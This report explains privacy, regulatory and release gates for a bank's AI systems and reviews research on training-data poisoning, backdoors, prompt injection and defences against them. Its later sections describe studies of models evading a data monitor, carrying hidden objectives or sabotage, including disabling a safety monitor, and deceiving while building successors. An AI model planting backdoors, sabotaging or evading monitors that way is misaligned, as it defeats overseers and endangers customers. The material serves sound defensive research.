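Under Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. One case the article names is extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. A model that scores the bank's loan applicants fits this description, and the fraud classifier probably does too, because it can block a customer's card.

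The assessment has to describe the processing and its purpose, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and list the measures against those risks. For the assistant, the bank would explain that it wants to fine-tune a model on past support conversations. It would then have to consider whether 5,000 conversations without names would work as well as 500,000 complete ones.

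The bank must ask its data protection officer for advice. The GDPR forbids the bank to tell the officer how to do this job, but the bank decides. If the assessment shows a high risk that the bank can't reduce, the bank must consult the national data protection authority before it starts the processing. The authority has eight weeks to reply, or up to 14 in complex cases, and can forbid it.

The assessment is about harm to people. The 200 false reports belong in it because a poisoned classifier lets thieves spend customers' money, but a team could easily miss that connection and leave them out.

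The AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment for some deployers, including those that score people's creditworthiness. The bank has to work out whom the loan model will affect, how it could harm them and how staff will oversee it. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act so that a deployer may refer to its data protection assessment, or copy parts of it, where the two overlap. This saves work, but a risk the bank missed in the first assessment will probably be missing from the second.

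### Whether the project may use the data

Under the GDPR, an organisation collects personal data for stated purposes and generally needs consent or a legal basis to reuse it for an incompatible one. The bank's customers wrote to its support staff to get a card unblocked or a fee explained, and training an assistant on their messages is a new purpose. The bank has to decide whether the two purposes are compatible, based on how closely they are linked, how sensitive the messages are and how the reuse could affect the customers.

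The decision has to cover later changes too, such as adding customers' locations to the fraud classifier halfway through modelling. The GDPR requires the bank to review its assessment when the risk changes, but the analysts may not realise that a new column counts as such a change. The bank could set up its database to stop the training pipeline reading a field until the data protection officer's department has recorded an approval for that purpose. Analysts who forgot to ask would then get an error message.

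Article 10 of the AI Act covers the data for high-risk systems. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers to manage the source of the data, the original purpose of any personal data, labelling, possible biases and gaps. The data must also be as free of errors as possible, but a low overall error rate can hide planted labels, as it does in the fraud data.

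Article 10 also requires providers to address their assumptions about what the data is supposed to measure, and this requirement would help more. For the loan model, one assumption is that applicants state their true income. A reviewer who saw that assumption written down would naturally ask who might lie and what the bank does about it. The fraud classifier is exempt from Article 10, but the bank could still write down a similar assumption about customer reports.

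### Choosing epsilon before training

For the assistant, one privacy decision has a number attached. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the result of a computation. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one customer's data, and for any set S of possible results,

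Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Pr means probability, and e is about 2.718. The procedure must include randomness, or there would be no probabilities to compare. Epsilon (ε) is the privacy limit, and a smaller value means stronger protection. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails, perhaps one in ten million for a bank with a million customers.

With ε = 1, including a customer's conversations in the training data can make any particular result at most 2.72 times as likely as leaving them out, apart from the small allowance δ. If an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain customer's conversations were included, having the model file can raise that to at most about 73%, because 2.72 divided by 3.72 is 0.73. The table ignores δ and also gives the share of training customers whom an attacker could identify while wrongly naming 1% of the customers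 who were not in the training data.

| ε | e^ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Most training customers an attacker can identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | Almost all |

These are worst-case limits, and real attacks usually achieve less. But a supplier who advertises "differential privacy" without giving ε has promised very little.

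In 2016, Abadi and colleagues published the usual method for training neural networks with differential privacy. At each training step, the algorithm calculates how each record would change the model's parameters and shrinks any change above a fixed size. It then adds the changes together, adds random noise in proportion to that fixed size, and updates the model. The algorithm also tracks how much of the privacy budget ε has been used, and training stops when the budget is used up.

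The bank has to add the noise during training, so it must choose ε before training starts. If it trains the assistant without noise, the parameters may contain a customer's details. The bank could still add noise to the finished model's answers, which limits what an outsider can learn by asking questions but gives no protection if the model file leaks. To protect the file, it would have to retrain the model with noise.

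The bank also has to choose the unit that the guarantee protects, such as a conversation or a customer. If it sets ε = 1 for each conversation, the guarantee for a customer with 20 conversations may be as weak as ε = 20, which is almost worthless. Test runs also add to the total. Ten trial models trained on the same conversations, each with ε = 1, have a total ε of 10 by the simplest accounting, although more careful accounting can reduce this.

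Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act sets a value for ε. Data scientists will want a high value, because noise lowers accuracy and hides rare patterns first, while a privacy officer will want a low one. The officer has more influence before training, because once the two have seen an accurate model trained without noise, the officer has to argue against something that already works. For the fraud classifier, a low ε could hide many frauds, since most are rare patterns. It would also give little protection against the attacker, because the limit on 200 records acting together is 200 times weaker than the limit on one.

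### The draft ISO/IEC 27091

A new international standard, ISO/IEC 27091, will offer guidance on privacy decisions for AI. It is meant to help organisations identify privacy risks throughout the AI system life cycle, evaluate the consequences and treat the risks. According to ISO, it suits organisations of every type and size. ISO/IEC (2026) registered the final draft on 13 July 2026, the stage at which national members vote on a nearly fixed text.

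The scope is wider than the training data. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27091* notes that AI systems can link information from separate sources to one person or infer sensitive details. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this, because a model trained without any of a customer's records could still infer from her pharmacy payments that she is pregnant. The bank therefore needs a privacy decision about each use of a model, as well as one about its training.

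ISO/IEC 27091 gives guidance but sets no requirements, so nobody can refuse a project for not following it. A data protection officer could still use it to decide what questions to ask.

### Whether to release: the AI Act's duties and dates

Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that credit scoring is a high-risk use, so the AI Act's main duties apply to the bank's loan model. The bank is both provider and deployer because it built the model for its own use. The assistant is not high-risk as long as it only answers support questions.

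According to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, the duties for listed uses such as credit scoring were moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, were moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In the amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), EU legislators explained that delays in standards and in national arrangements for assessing conformity had made compliance harder than expected.

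Formally, the new dates apply to the sections that classify high-risk systems and set out most of the duties, not to Articles 43 and 72, which are in other parts of the Act. But the bank has no high-risk system to assess or monitor under those articles until the classification rules apply, so in practice the new dates affect them too.

| Moment | Article | What the bank must do for the loan model |
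|---|---|---|
| Before development and throughout | 17 | Keep a written quality management system |
| From design to retirement | 9 | Identify, evaluate and reduce risks, and judge whether the rest are acceptable |
| Before training | 10 | Check the origin, labelling, biases and gaps of the data |
| In design, and for as long as the system runs | 15 | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
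| Before release | 9 and 43 | Test against thresholds, then assess conformity |
| In use | 72 | Monitor performance under a written plan |
| After a substantial modification | 43 | Assess conformity again |

The testing rule in the European Commission's *Article 9* is the most useful for a gate. It requires providers to test before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". If the bank had required the loan model to identify 80% of later defaults and the model managed 76%, the team couldn't quietly change the target to 75%. It could improve the model, or explain a new target to whoever approves the release.

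The cybersecurity duty is broader. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, against the same five kinds of threat as in the draft standard prEN 18282, from data poisoning to model flaws. Providers must also guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later training data. For example, a loan model learns only from people who got a loan, so if it wrongly rejects a group, it gets no repayment data from that group to correct the error.

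The European Commission's *Article 17* requires the quality management system to include procedures for managing modifications, a schedule of tests before, during and after development, and a record of who is responsible for what. A bank can meet these requirements by following the financial rules on internal governance that already apply to it, except for those on risk management, monitoring after release and the reporting of serious incidents.

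The bank would approve its own loan model in the conformity assessment, although this looks like the strongest gate because the model may not go into service without it. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider carries out the assessment itself for most listed uses, including credit scoring. Notified bodies, which are outside assessors that a member state has designated, take part only for some biometric systems and for products whose own rules call for one. A supervisor might examine the documents later, but the assessment itself does not require an independent reviewer.

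The Act will cover a high-risk system already in use before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If the bank installs the loan model in November 2027 and never redesigns it, the model may never have to pass the gate.

### Independent validation in American banks

American bank supervisors have focused on who does the checking. In 2011 they published guidance, SR 11-7, on the risk that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is faulty or misused. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April, replaces it.

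The central idea is "effective challenge", critical analysis of the model by objective experts from development through monitoring. The experts need enough knowledge to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. At the bank, a junior validator who found the false reports but couldn't delay Friday's release would lack that standing.

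Validation generally takes place before a model's first use. The validators examine whether the design, assumptions and choice of data make sense. They compare the model's outputs with actual outcomes, and they check during use whether the model still performs as expected. A business that can't wait may start using the model early, but the Federal Reserve advises telling the people concerned about its limitations and adding controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

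The comparison with real outcomes would help against the bank's attacker only if the validators didn't rely on the same customer reports. An independent validator would have good reason to ask for a sample of payments to be checked by telephone, since the validator's job is to question the builders' assumptions.

The same approach applies to bought models, even though a supplier may not reveal its code or data. Internal auditors generally assess whether the validators work rigorously, rather than repeating the validation. An auditor at the bank could take ten releases from the past year and look at what the validators asked, what answers they got and whether anything changed as a result.

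The revised guidance is not enforceable. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although they may still act on unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving, so it would cover the fraud classifier but not the assistant that reads customers' email. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three agencies, announced plans in *Model Risk Management* (2026) to ask banks for information about their use of both kinds of AI.

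An American bank that chose to follow the guidance would have an independent reviewer check a loan model. The AI Act requires a European bank to have the model assessed, but lets the bank carry out the assessment itself.

### Whether to keep running, and how to retire

Releasing a system requires somebody's approval, but a system already in use can keep running without any further decision. Article 72 of the AI Act tries to make providers reconsider whether it should. According to the European Commission's *Article 72*, they must collect and analyse performance data for the system's whole lifetime, so that they can judge whether it still complies. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, which could leave a bank only three months before the duties begin.

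The bank could make this a real gate by giving each approval an end date, after which the loan model stops scoring applicants unless an independent reviewer renews the approval. Staff would have to be ready to handle applications by hand, or the reviewer would have no practical choice but to renew.

When the bank retires a system, it has to decide separately what to do with the system, its data and its records. The GDPR doesn't allow the bank to keep personal data longer than its purpose requires. If a provider has used sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias in a model, the amended AI Act requires it to delete that data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. But the Act requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years after a system goes into service, so the bank can't simply erase the project folder.

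Customer data is harder to remove from archived model files, because deleting a customer's row from a table doesn't remove what last year's assistant learned from it. If the bank trained the assistant with a small ε, the file would be nearly the same without that customer, so keeping it does the customer little harm. Otherwise, the bank may have to delete the file or retrain the model. The choice of ε before training therefore also affects how easily the bank can retire the assistant.

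### Gates for frontier models

For the most capable models, governments have begun to take part in the release decision. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

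The government clearly had the power to stop a release, but it is less clear what a model must do to pass. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials were withholding details of the framework in early November. A gate usually has stated criteria. Without them, a developer can't prepare for the decision, and outsiders can't tell whether a refusal was about safety.

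A check before release also comes too late for some risks, because a developer can use a new model internally for months first. The model may write code for its successor, choose the successor's training data or run its tests. If it does this badly or deceptively, the fault could pass into the successor before either model is released.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a gate under which a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next. Amodei also wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training, but opposes a general pause. Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let established companies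 shape the rules in their own favour.

Sacks's criticism is about who would benefit, but the plan could be sensible even if Anthropic gained from it. Ninety days give evaluators time to examine a model, but waiting doesn't make it safe, so the rule also needs criteria for what happens if they find a problem. It needs a definition of "much stronger" as well. If the rule compared each model only with the previous one, a developer could avoid the wait by making five small improvements in a row.

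### Gates and weekly retraining

Critics argue that gates suit a system that a team releases once and then leaves alone. If an independent reviewer spent two days on each of the bank's fifty or so fraud classifiers a year, the reviews would take about 100 working days, and new kinds of fraud would get through while each classifier waited. If the reviewer spent ten minutes on each, the approval would provide little assurance.

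The usual reply is to approve a range of changes in advance. The AI Act allows this for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented at the first conformity assessment don't count as a substantial modification, so they need no new assessment. Retraining a bank's loan model offline may fall outside the narrow definition of continuous learning in ISO/IEC 22989, but planned retraining should still need no new assessment, because the first one covered it.

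The fraud classifier is outside these rules, but the bank could use the same method. The reviewer would approve the type of model, the fields it uses and the sources of its data. The reviewer would also set limits, for example:

- no more than three customer reports from any account in a week's data;
- recall of at least 85% on payments that staff have checked by telephone;
- no group of similar payments that has doubled in size.

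The pipeline would release any classifier inside these limits and send the others to the reviewer.

The limits have to cover the data, because the poisoned classifier would meet the recall target. They also have to be loose enough to keep the reviewer's workload manageable. Suppose the bank sorts payments into 300 groups, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doubling in a given week for innocent reasons. At least one group will then double in about 26% of weeks, so the reviewer will see roughly 13 classifiers a year instead of fifty. These would include the poisoned one, because the attacker's group doubled.

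A patient attacker could avoid this by adding ten payments in the first week, 20 in the second and so on, up to 200 in the twentieth. The group would never grow by more than about 5% from one week to the next. The bank would notice only if it compared each week's data with the data the reviewer had originally approved. That data goes out of date as customers' habits change, so the reviewer would have to examine and approve a new baseline, perhaps every six months, and look closely at any group that had grown steadily since the last one.

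## Early checks or limits on the running system

The patient attacker could stay inside every limit the reviewer set. Supporters of controls at every stage would respond by checking customer reports more thoroughly, because training spreads the false pattern through the classifier's parameters, and nobody can simply delete it afterward. Others would accept that some false reports will get in and limit the damage, for example by asking cardholders to confirm large payments whatever the classifier's score. The bank can do some of each, but both cost money and annoy honest customers, so it needs to know how far one can replace the other.

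The choice between early checks and limits on the running system depends on whether people can find or remove an early fault later, and on whether such limits prevent harm when nobody checked earlier. Most of the experiments concern language models like the one in the bank's assistant. The evidence supports a different choice for poisoning than for prompt injection.

### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

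*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an impractical amount of text. Souly, Rando and their colleagues, who wrote the paper, worked mainly at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

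The researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. They chose a harmless behaviour, which was to write gibberish after the trigger phrase. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the ordinary ones. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of text. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

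The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the step the bank carries out itself. They taught an existing model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. How often the trigger worked depended on the number of poisoned examples, and hardly changed when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

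An error rate is therefore a poor guide to the danger, for the assistant as well as the fraud classifier. The result also casts doubt on NSA's suggestion of outnumbering poisoned records with clean ones. The bank's fraud data differs, though, because some of its honest payments fit the attacker's pattern, whereas the clean text in these experiments never contained the trigger and so did not contradict the backdoor.

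Souly and colleagues planted only simple behaviours, and they did not test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. An attacker who wanted the bank's assistant to send out account details under rare conditions might need many more than 250 documents, or might fail.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Two 2024 studies had already tested whether backdoors survive later training. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors and then applied safety training, and the backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models. However, they did not plant them during pre-training, the stage that an outsider who can only publish web pages would have to target. Zhang and colleagues did poison the pre-training data, and their gibberish backdoor survived two kinds of later training, one on example answers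 and one on pairs of better and worse answers. But their models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on less text than is normal for their size. Souly and colleagues call these findings inconclusive.

In a small test of their own, they took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Once the trigger worked nearly every time, they continued training on clean text only for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Because they compared only three mixtures, they drew no general rule.

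So clean training may eventually remove a backdoor, and the researchers could watch it fade because they knew the trigger. The bank could not tell when to stop training, because it would not know the trigger or whether there was one.

A model can also pass ordinary tests and still be misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways its developers did not want. A 2026 study led by Jan Dubiński examined the standard remedies for misalignment, including mixing in harmless data and further training on good answers. These remedies removed the bad behaviour on ordinary prompts, but it came back when a prompt resembled the original training material.

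### Training data that passes inspection

If later training can't reliably remove a fault, inspecting the data beforehand matters more. Two studies from autumn 2026 show how inspection can fail.

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers told a Claude model to produce training data that would make a small research model misaligned while passing an automatic monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses on its real training data. Claude could practise against the monitor. Given enough attempts, it produced data that the monitor classified as harmless but that made the model trained on it misbehave.

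The researchers deliberately favoured the attacker by providing a copy of the monitor to practise on, which an outside attacker normally wouldn't have. Screening is only one of Anthropic's defences. The experiment shows that such data exists, but not how often a real attacker would find it. It also gives developers a reason to protect the monitor itself, because practice helped the attack succeed. A bank would give attackers the same advantage if it let anyone test reports against its data checks without limit.

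The other study, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), found a problem that even a very good monitor could miss. Poisoned examples had little or no effect on models when used alone, but models trained on a mix of the same kind of examples and clean ones learned a backdoor. The first three rows of the table are for Qwen3-8B, a small language model with public parameters, and the last is for a simple program that recognises handwritten digits.

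| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned data without the clean examples | Mixed with clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writes like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reads other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Without the trigger, the models behaved almost normally. The misalignment result is the most worrying but also the smallest, because the untrained model already gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time.

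Clarke and colleagues explain the effect by which feature the model learns to associate with the odd behaviour. In the poisoned examples, the trigger always appears with a certain kind of task, so either one could predict the behaviour. The model learns to associate the behaviour with the task, because the task is the more prominent feature. The behaviour then stays hidden in ordinary conversation, where that task doesn't come up. Clean examples show the same task without the trigger or the behaviour, which leaves only the trigger as a predictor.

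They put this into a simple formula, in which L is the share of the behaviour that the model shows when it sees the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The value q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises it to 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 76%. The experiment gave 0% and 72%. The formula reproduces the general shape of the results, but this isn't independent confirmation, because Clarke and colleagues chose the constants themselves.

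If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and L stays near 3%. This fits the experiments too. When the team replaced all the clean examples with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. When it replaced only half, the rate fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the answers to the instructions.

The team used small models, mostly trained adapters, and did not test pre-training. Nobody knows yet whether the effect is common in practice. If it is, a bank that buys a set of support conversations should test the model trained on the full mixture of that set and its own conversations. A trial model trained on the purchased set alone could look fine, and the assistant could still acquire a backdoor once the bank added its own conversations, which are the kind of clean examples that can cause this. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that mark where data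 came from, such as a supplier's template, before mixing sources, though they haven't tested this.

### Finding a fault in a finished model

Auditors can sometimes find a hidden behaviour without knowing what to look for. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, researchers trained a language model to pursue an objective it would not reveal and gave it to four teams, who knew neither the objective nor how the model had been trained. Three teams found the objective. Their methods included examining the model's internal workings, testing it with unusual prompts and searching its training data.

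Anthropic reported a similar test on its Alignment Science Blog in January 2026. An audit like one a developer would run before release identified all three models trained to commit sabotage and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But the sabotage was blatant, as when one model was asked to repair a crashing safety monitor and instead switched off all of the monitor's detection. The test did not include subtle sabotage, such as doing slightly worse work than the model could.

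These results favour late checks more than the poisoning experiments do, with two reservations. First, the auditors knew they were looking for something, while a tester at the bank would have a queue of ordinary models and a deadline. Second, searching the training data is a late check that works only if somebody kept the data earlier, so a team with the bank's downloaded model but not the provider's data could not use this method.

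Removal is easier for the bank's own classifier than for its assistant. Once the fraud team knows which reports were false, the engineers can delete them and retrain the classifier the same week. The bank has neither the data nor the computers to do that for the assistant's foundation model. It could only switch to another model or limit what the assistant can do.

### Why some doubt that training can stop prompt injection

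No check on training data could have found the malicious email. The only early defence would have been a model that resists hidden instructions, and some specialists think no amount of training can make a model do so reliably.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's NCSC in December 2025, David C argued that prompt injection lacks the complete remedy available for SQL injection. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command in SQL, a database language, into a web form and the database carries it out. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending their own command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because instructions and data reach it through the same channel. Filters, markers around outside text and special training are all attempts to add the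 missing boundary.

David C compares a language model to a deputy that other people can trick into using its authority, and calls it "inherently confusable". Developers should assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what those attacks can achieve. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, perhaps it shouldn't use a language model for the job.

The practical advice starts with minimal permissions, a rule known as least privilege. David C borrows a version for language models from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its permissions should drop to what that person would be allowed. At the bank, the assistant could look up an account while talking to a logged-in customer. While reading an email from an unknown address, it could do only what a stranger could, which is ask a question. It would then have no account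 details to send, even if it followed the hidden instructions. The drawback is that an honest customer who emailed about a blocked card would have to log in before getting a useful answer.

The other safeguards should be ordinary code that always gives the same output for the same input. Logs also help because an attacker usually needs several tries, so a series of refused requests may appear before the successful one.

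The doubters have not proved their case. David C writes that full protection may never be possible, but training has clearly made attacks harder. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard attack on several models without any added defence. The attack succeeded in 43% to 88% of cases against GPT-4o-mini, depending on the kind of task, and in 0.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5.

Whether 0.3% is low enough depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. If each email had a 0.3% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 1,000 emails would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The bank might accept that if a success produced a rude reply, but not if it released account records.

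### Designs that keep outside text from choosing actions

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states the principle behind most of these designs. Once an agent (a language model that can act through tools) has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action. According to the paper, general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models, and it proposes agents with narrower capabilities.

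CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, shows how this could work for the bank's assistant.

1. The system decides from the customer's own request, before it reads anything else, which steps to take. For "what does this merchant's email say I owe?", the steps are to open the email, find an amount and show it to the customer.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the amount.
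3. Ordinary code carries out the planned steps and tracks where each piece of information came from. It refuses to send account details to an address that came out of the email.

The email can still cause a wrong answer, for example by stating a false amount. It can't add a step.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel and office work. They used a fixed attack and then an adaptive one, which a program revised up to six times based on which earlier attempts had worked. Filters that look for suspicious text did badly against the adaptive attack. For example, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half, because it removed harmless text they needed.

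Designs that limit actions resisted attacks better. Three of them kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every kind of task under either attack. Progent and ROPE lowered task completion by at most 7 percentage points, while DRIFT lowered it by 18 points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL gave the best protection overall but lowered task completion the most on four of the five models.

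An agent was also much easier to attack when told to do whatever a document asks than when told to change an address to a stated value. With PIGuard in place on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded on 54.2% of the open-ended requests and 17.3% of the precise ones. If the user has already told the agent to follow the text, the attacker's text doesn't need to look like an instruction. The bank could make its assistant safer just by not giving it jobs such as "deal with this email".

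In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured combinations of defences on the same simulated tasks, mainly with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The light combination in the table puts markers around outside text and restricts the agent to a short list of tools. MELON, like CaMeL, changes how the agent itself works.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Text processed, compared with no defence |
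|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | 1 |
| Light combination of two | 77.5% | 0.4% | 0.60 |
| Combination of four | 5.0% | 0.0% | More than 3 |
| MELON | 50.0% | 0.0% | 1.32 |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 0.0% | 4.86 |

The light combination costs less to run than no defence because the agent has fewer tools to read about, but the agent can still misuse the tools it keeps. With CaMeL or MELON, the agent made no calls that change anything, such as sending a message, in any attacked run. This was safe partly because the agent did not complete the users' own tasks that required such calls.

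A design of this kind also needs someone to specify what each task permits. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports that its design, CoDA, allowed no successful attacks, no matter how many attempts the attacker had. But the test used ideal permissions, written for each task by someone who knew exactly what it needed. The bank might be able to write such permissions for five kinds of support question, but could hardly do so for an assistant that helps staff with anything they ask.

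*INFUSE* (2026) has the clearest evidence against limiting agents' actions. In its tests of agents that type commands to a computer, neither of the two designs that limit actions clearly lowered the success of attacks, and Progent cut task completion by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. The only added defence that measurably helped was a model trained to resist injection. The researchers had to adapt both designs to this setting, and their conclusion covers only those adaptations. The results probably differ because a single command line can do almost anything, so its permitted actions are much harder to list than those of a bank's address form.

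Limits on actions therefore look strongest where the useful actions are few enough to list, as with the support assistant. Otherwise, training the model may be the better of two imperfect defences, and the bank can use both.

### When several checks miss the same faults

Security guidance usually recommends several layers of controls. How much another layer adds depends on whether it catches what the others miss, and a calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much this can vary.

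Suppose the bank checks incoming data, the trained model and the running system, and these checks miss 10%, 50% and 20% of faults respectively. If the misses are independent, 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20, or 1%, of faults get past all three. But the faults the first check misses may also be hard for the other two to catch. In the worst case, the other two miss all of them, so 10% of faults get through and the second and third checks add nothing. If the checks tend to miss different faults, the share that gets through can be below 1%.

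With the same numbers, removing the first check lets through 10% of faults if the misses are independent, and up to 20% if they coincide. The check on the running system could make up for the missing early one, but it would have to miss only 2% of faults instead of 20% to bring the total back to 1%, assuming independent misses.

Layered defences against prompt injection are more likely to miss the same inputs when the attacker knows about them and can look for an input that every layer misses. Chen and colleagues wrote attacks for particular combinations of defences, and 8% succeeded against the light combination of two. The same share succeeded against the combination of four, which had stopped every fixed attack. An automatic search with at most five attempts per task found a way past every combination they tried it on. Accidental faults are probably closer to independent, because nobody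 chooses them.

Extra layers can also interfere with each other. The combination of four defences failed 38 ordinary tasks, and Chen and colleagues traced 30 of those failures to interactions between defences that worked on their own. In one case, a defence added marker characters to all outside text, including a file's number, so the next tool reported that no such file existed. One repair, passing on information that a layer had been stripping out, raised task completion from 5% to 35%, and still no fixed attack succeeded.

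The bank's recall test, its comparison with last week's classifier and its monitoring of missed frauds all rely on customer reports, so they too can miss frauds that customers don't report. Adding either phone calls to cardholders or the confirmation rule for large payments, which don't depend on those reports, would help more than a fourth statistic based on them.

### Experiments that would settle the question

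The poisoning experiment that Souly and colleagues left for later is still missing. Researchers would poison the pre-training data of several models, give them the full training that a commercial assistant gets, and test whether the backdoor still works. The backdoor would need to cause a behaviour that matters, such as leaking data under rare conditions. Testers who didn't know the trigger would also have to look for it, since a backdoor that survives but is easy to find is a much smaller problem.

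Researchers could measure the value of early records with AuditBench (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 language models with hidden behaviours that the models don't disclose when asked. One group of auditors would receive only the finished models, and another would also receive the training data and the record of where it came from. Both groups would have the same number of hours. If they found about as many of the behaviours, the case for keeping detailed records would be much weaker. If the group with the records found many more, that would show that late checks can't replace them.

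A fair comparison of defences against prompt injection needs four versions of the same agent: an ordinary one, one with a model trained to resist, one with limits on its actions, and one with both. Attackers would know each version's defences and get the same number of attempts against each. Ordinary staff would write the permissions, since perfect ones are not available outside a laboratory. The researchers would need to publish which attacks succeeded against each version as well as the totals, because totals don't show whether two defences miss the same attacks.

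The bank could run a small experiment without waiting for any of this. Its analysts could copy a week's payment data, plant 200 false labels, record which ones they planted, and send the copy through every check up to a test release that never touches real payments. After ten rounds with different patterns, some sudden and some spread over twenty weeks, they would have a table of which checks missed which patterns. If two checks missed exactly the same patterns, the bank could drop one and spend the money on telephone calls.

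## What surveys and incidents show about practice

The bank's trial with planted labels would show which checks work when people carry them out, but not whether organisations use them or whether attackers strike at the stages where the checks are. The evidence on those two questions comes from polls, interviews and collections of incidents, and much of it is weaker than the reported figures make it seem.

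### Polls on CRISP-DM

KDnuggets, a website for data miners, asked its readers in 2002, 2004, 2007 and 2014 which methodology they mainly used. Between 150 and 200 people answered each time, and CRISP-DM came first in all four polls. *What is CRISP DM?*, published by Data Science PM, reports these results along with Data Science PM's own poll from August and September 2020, in which CRISP-DM got nearly half of 109 votes. SEMMA, a rival method from the software company SAS, got 1%.

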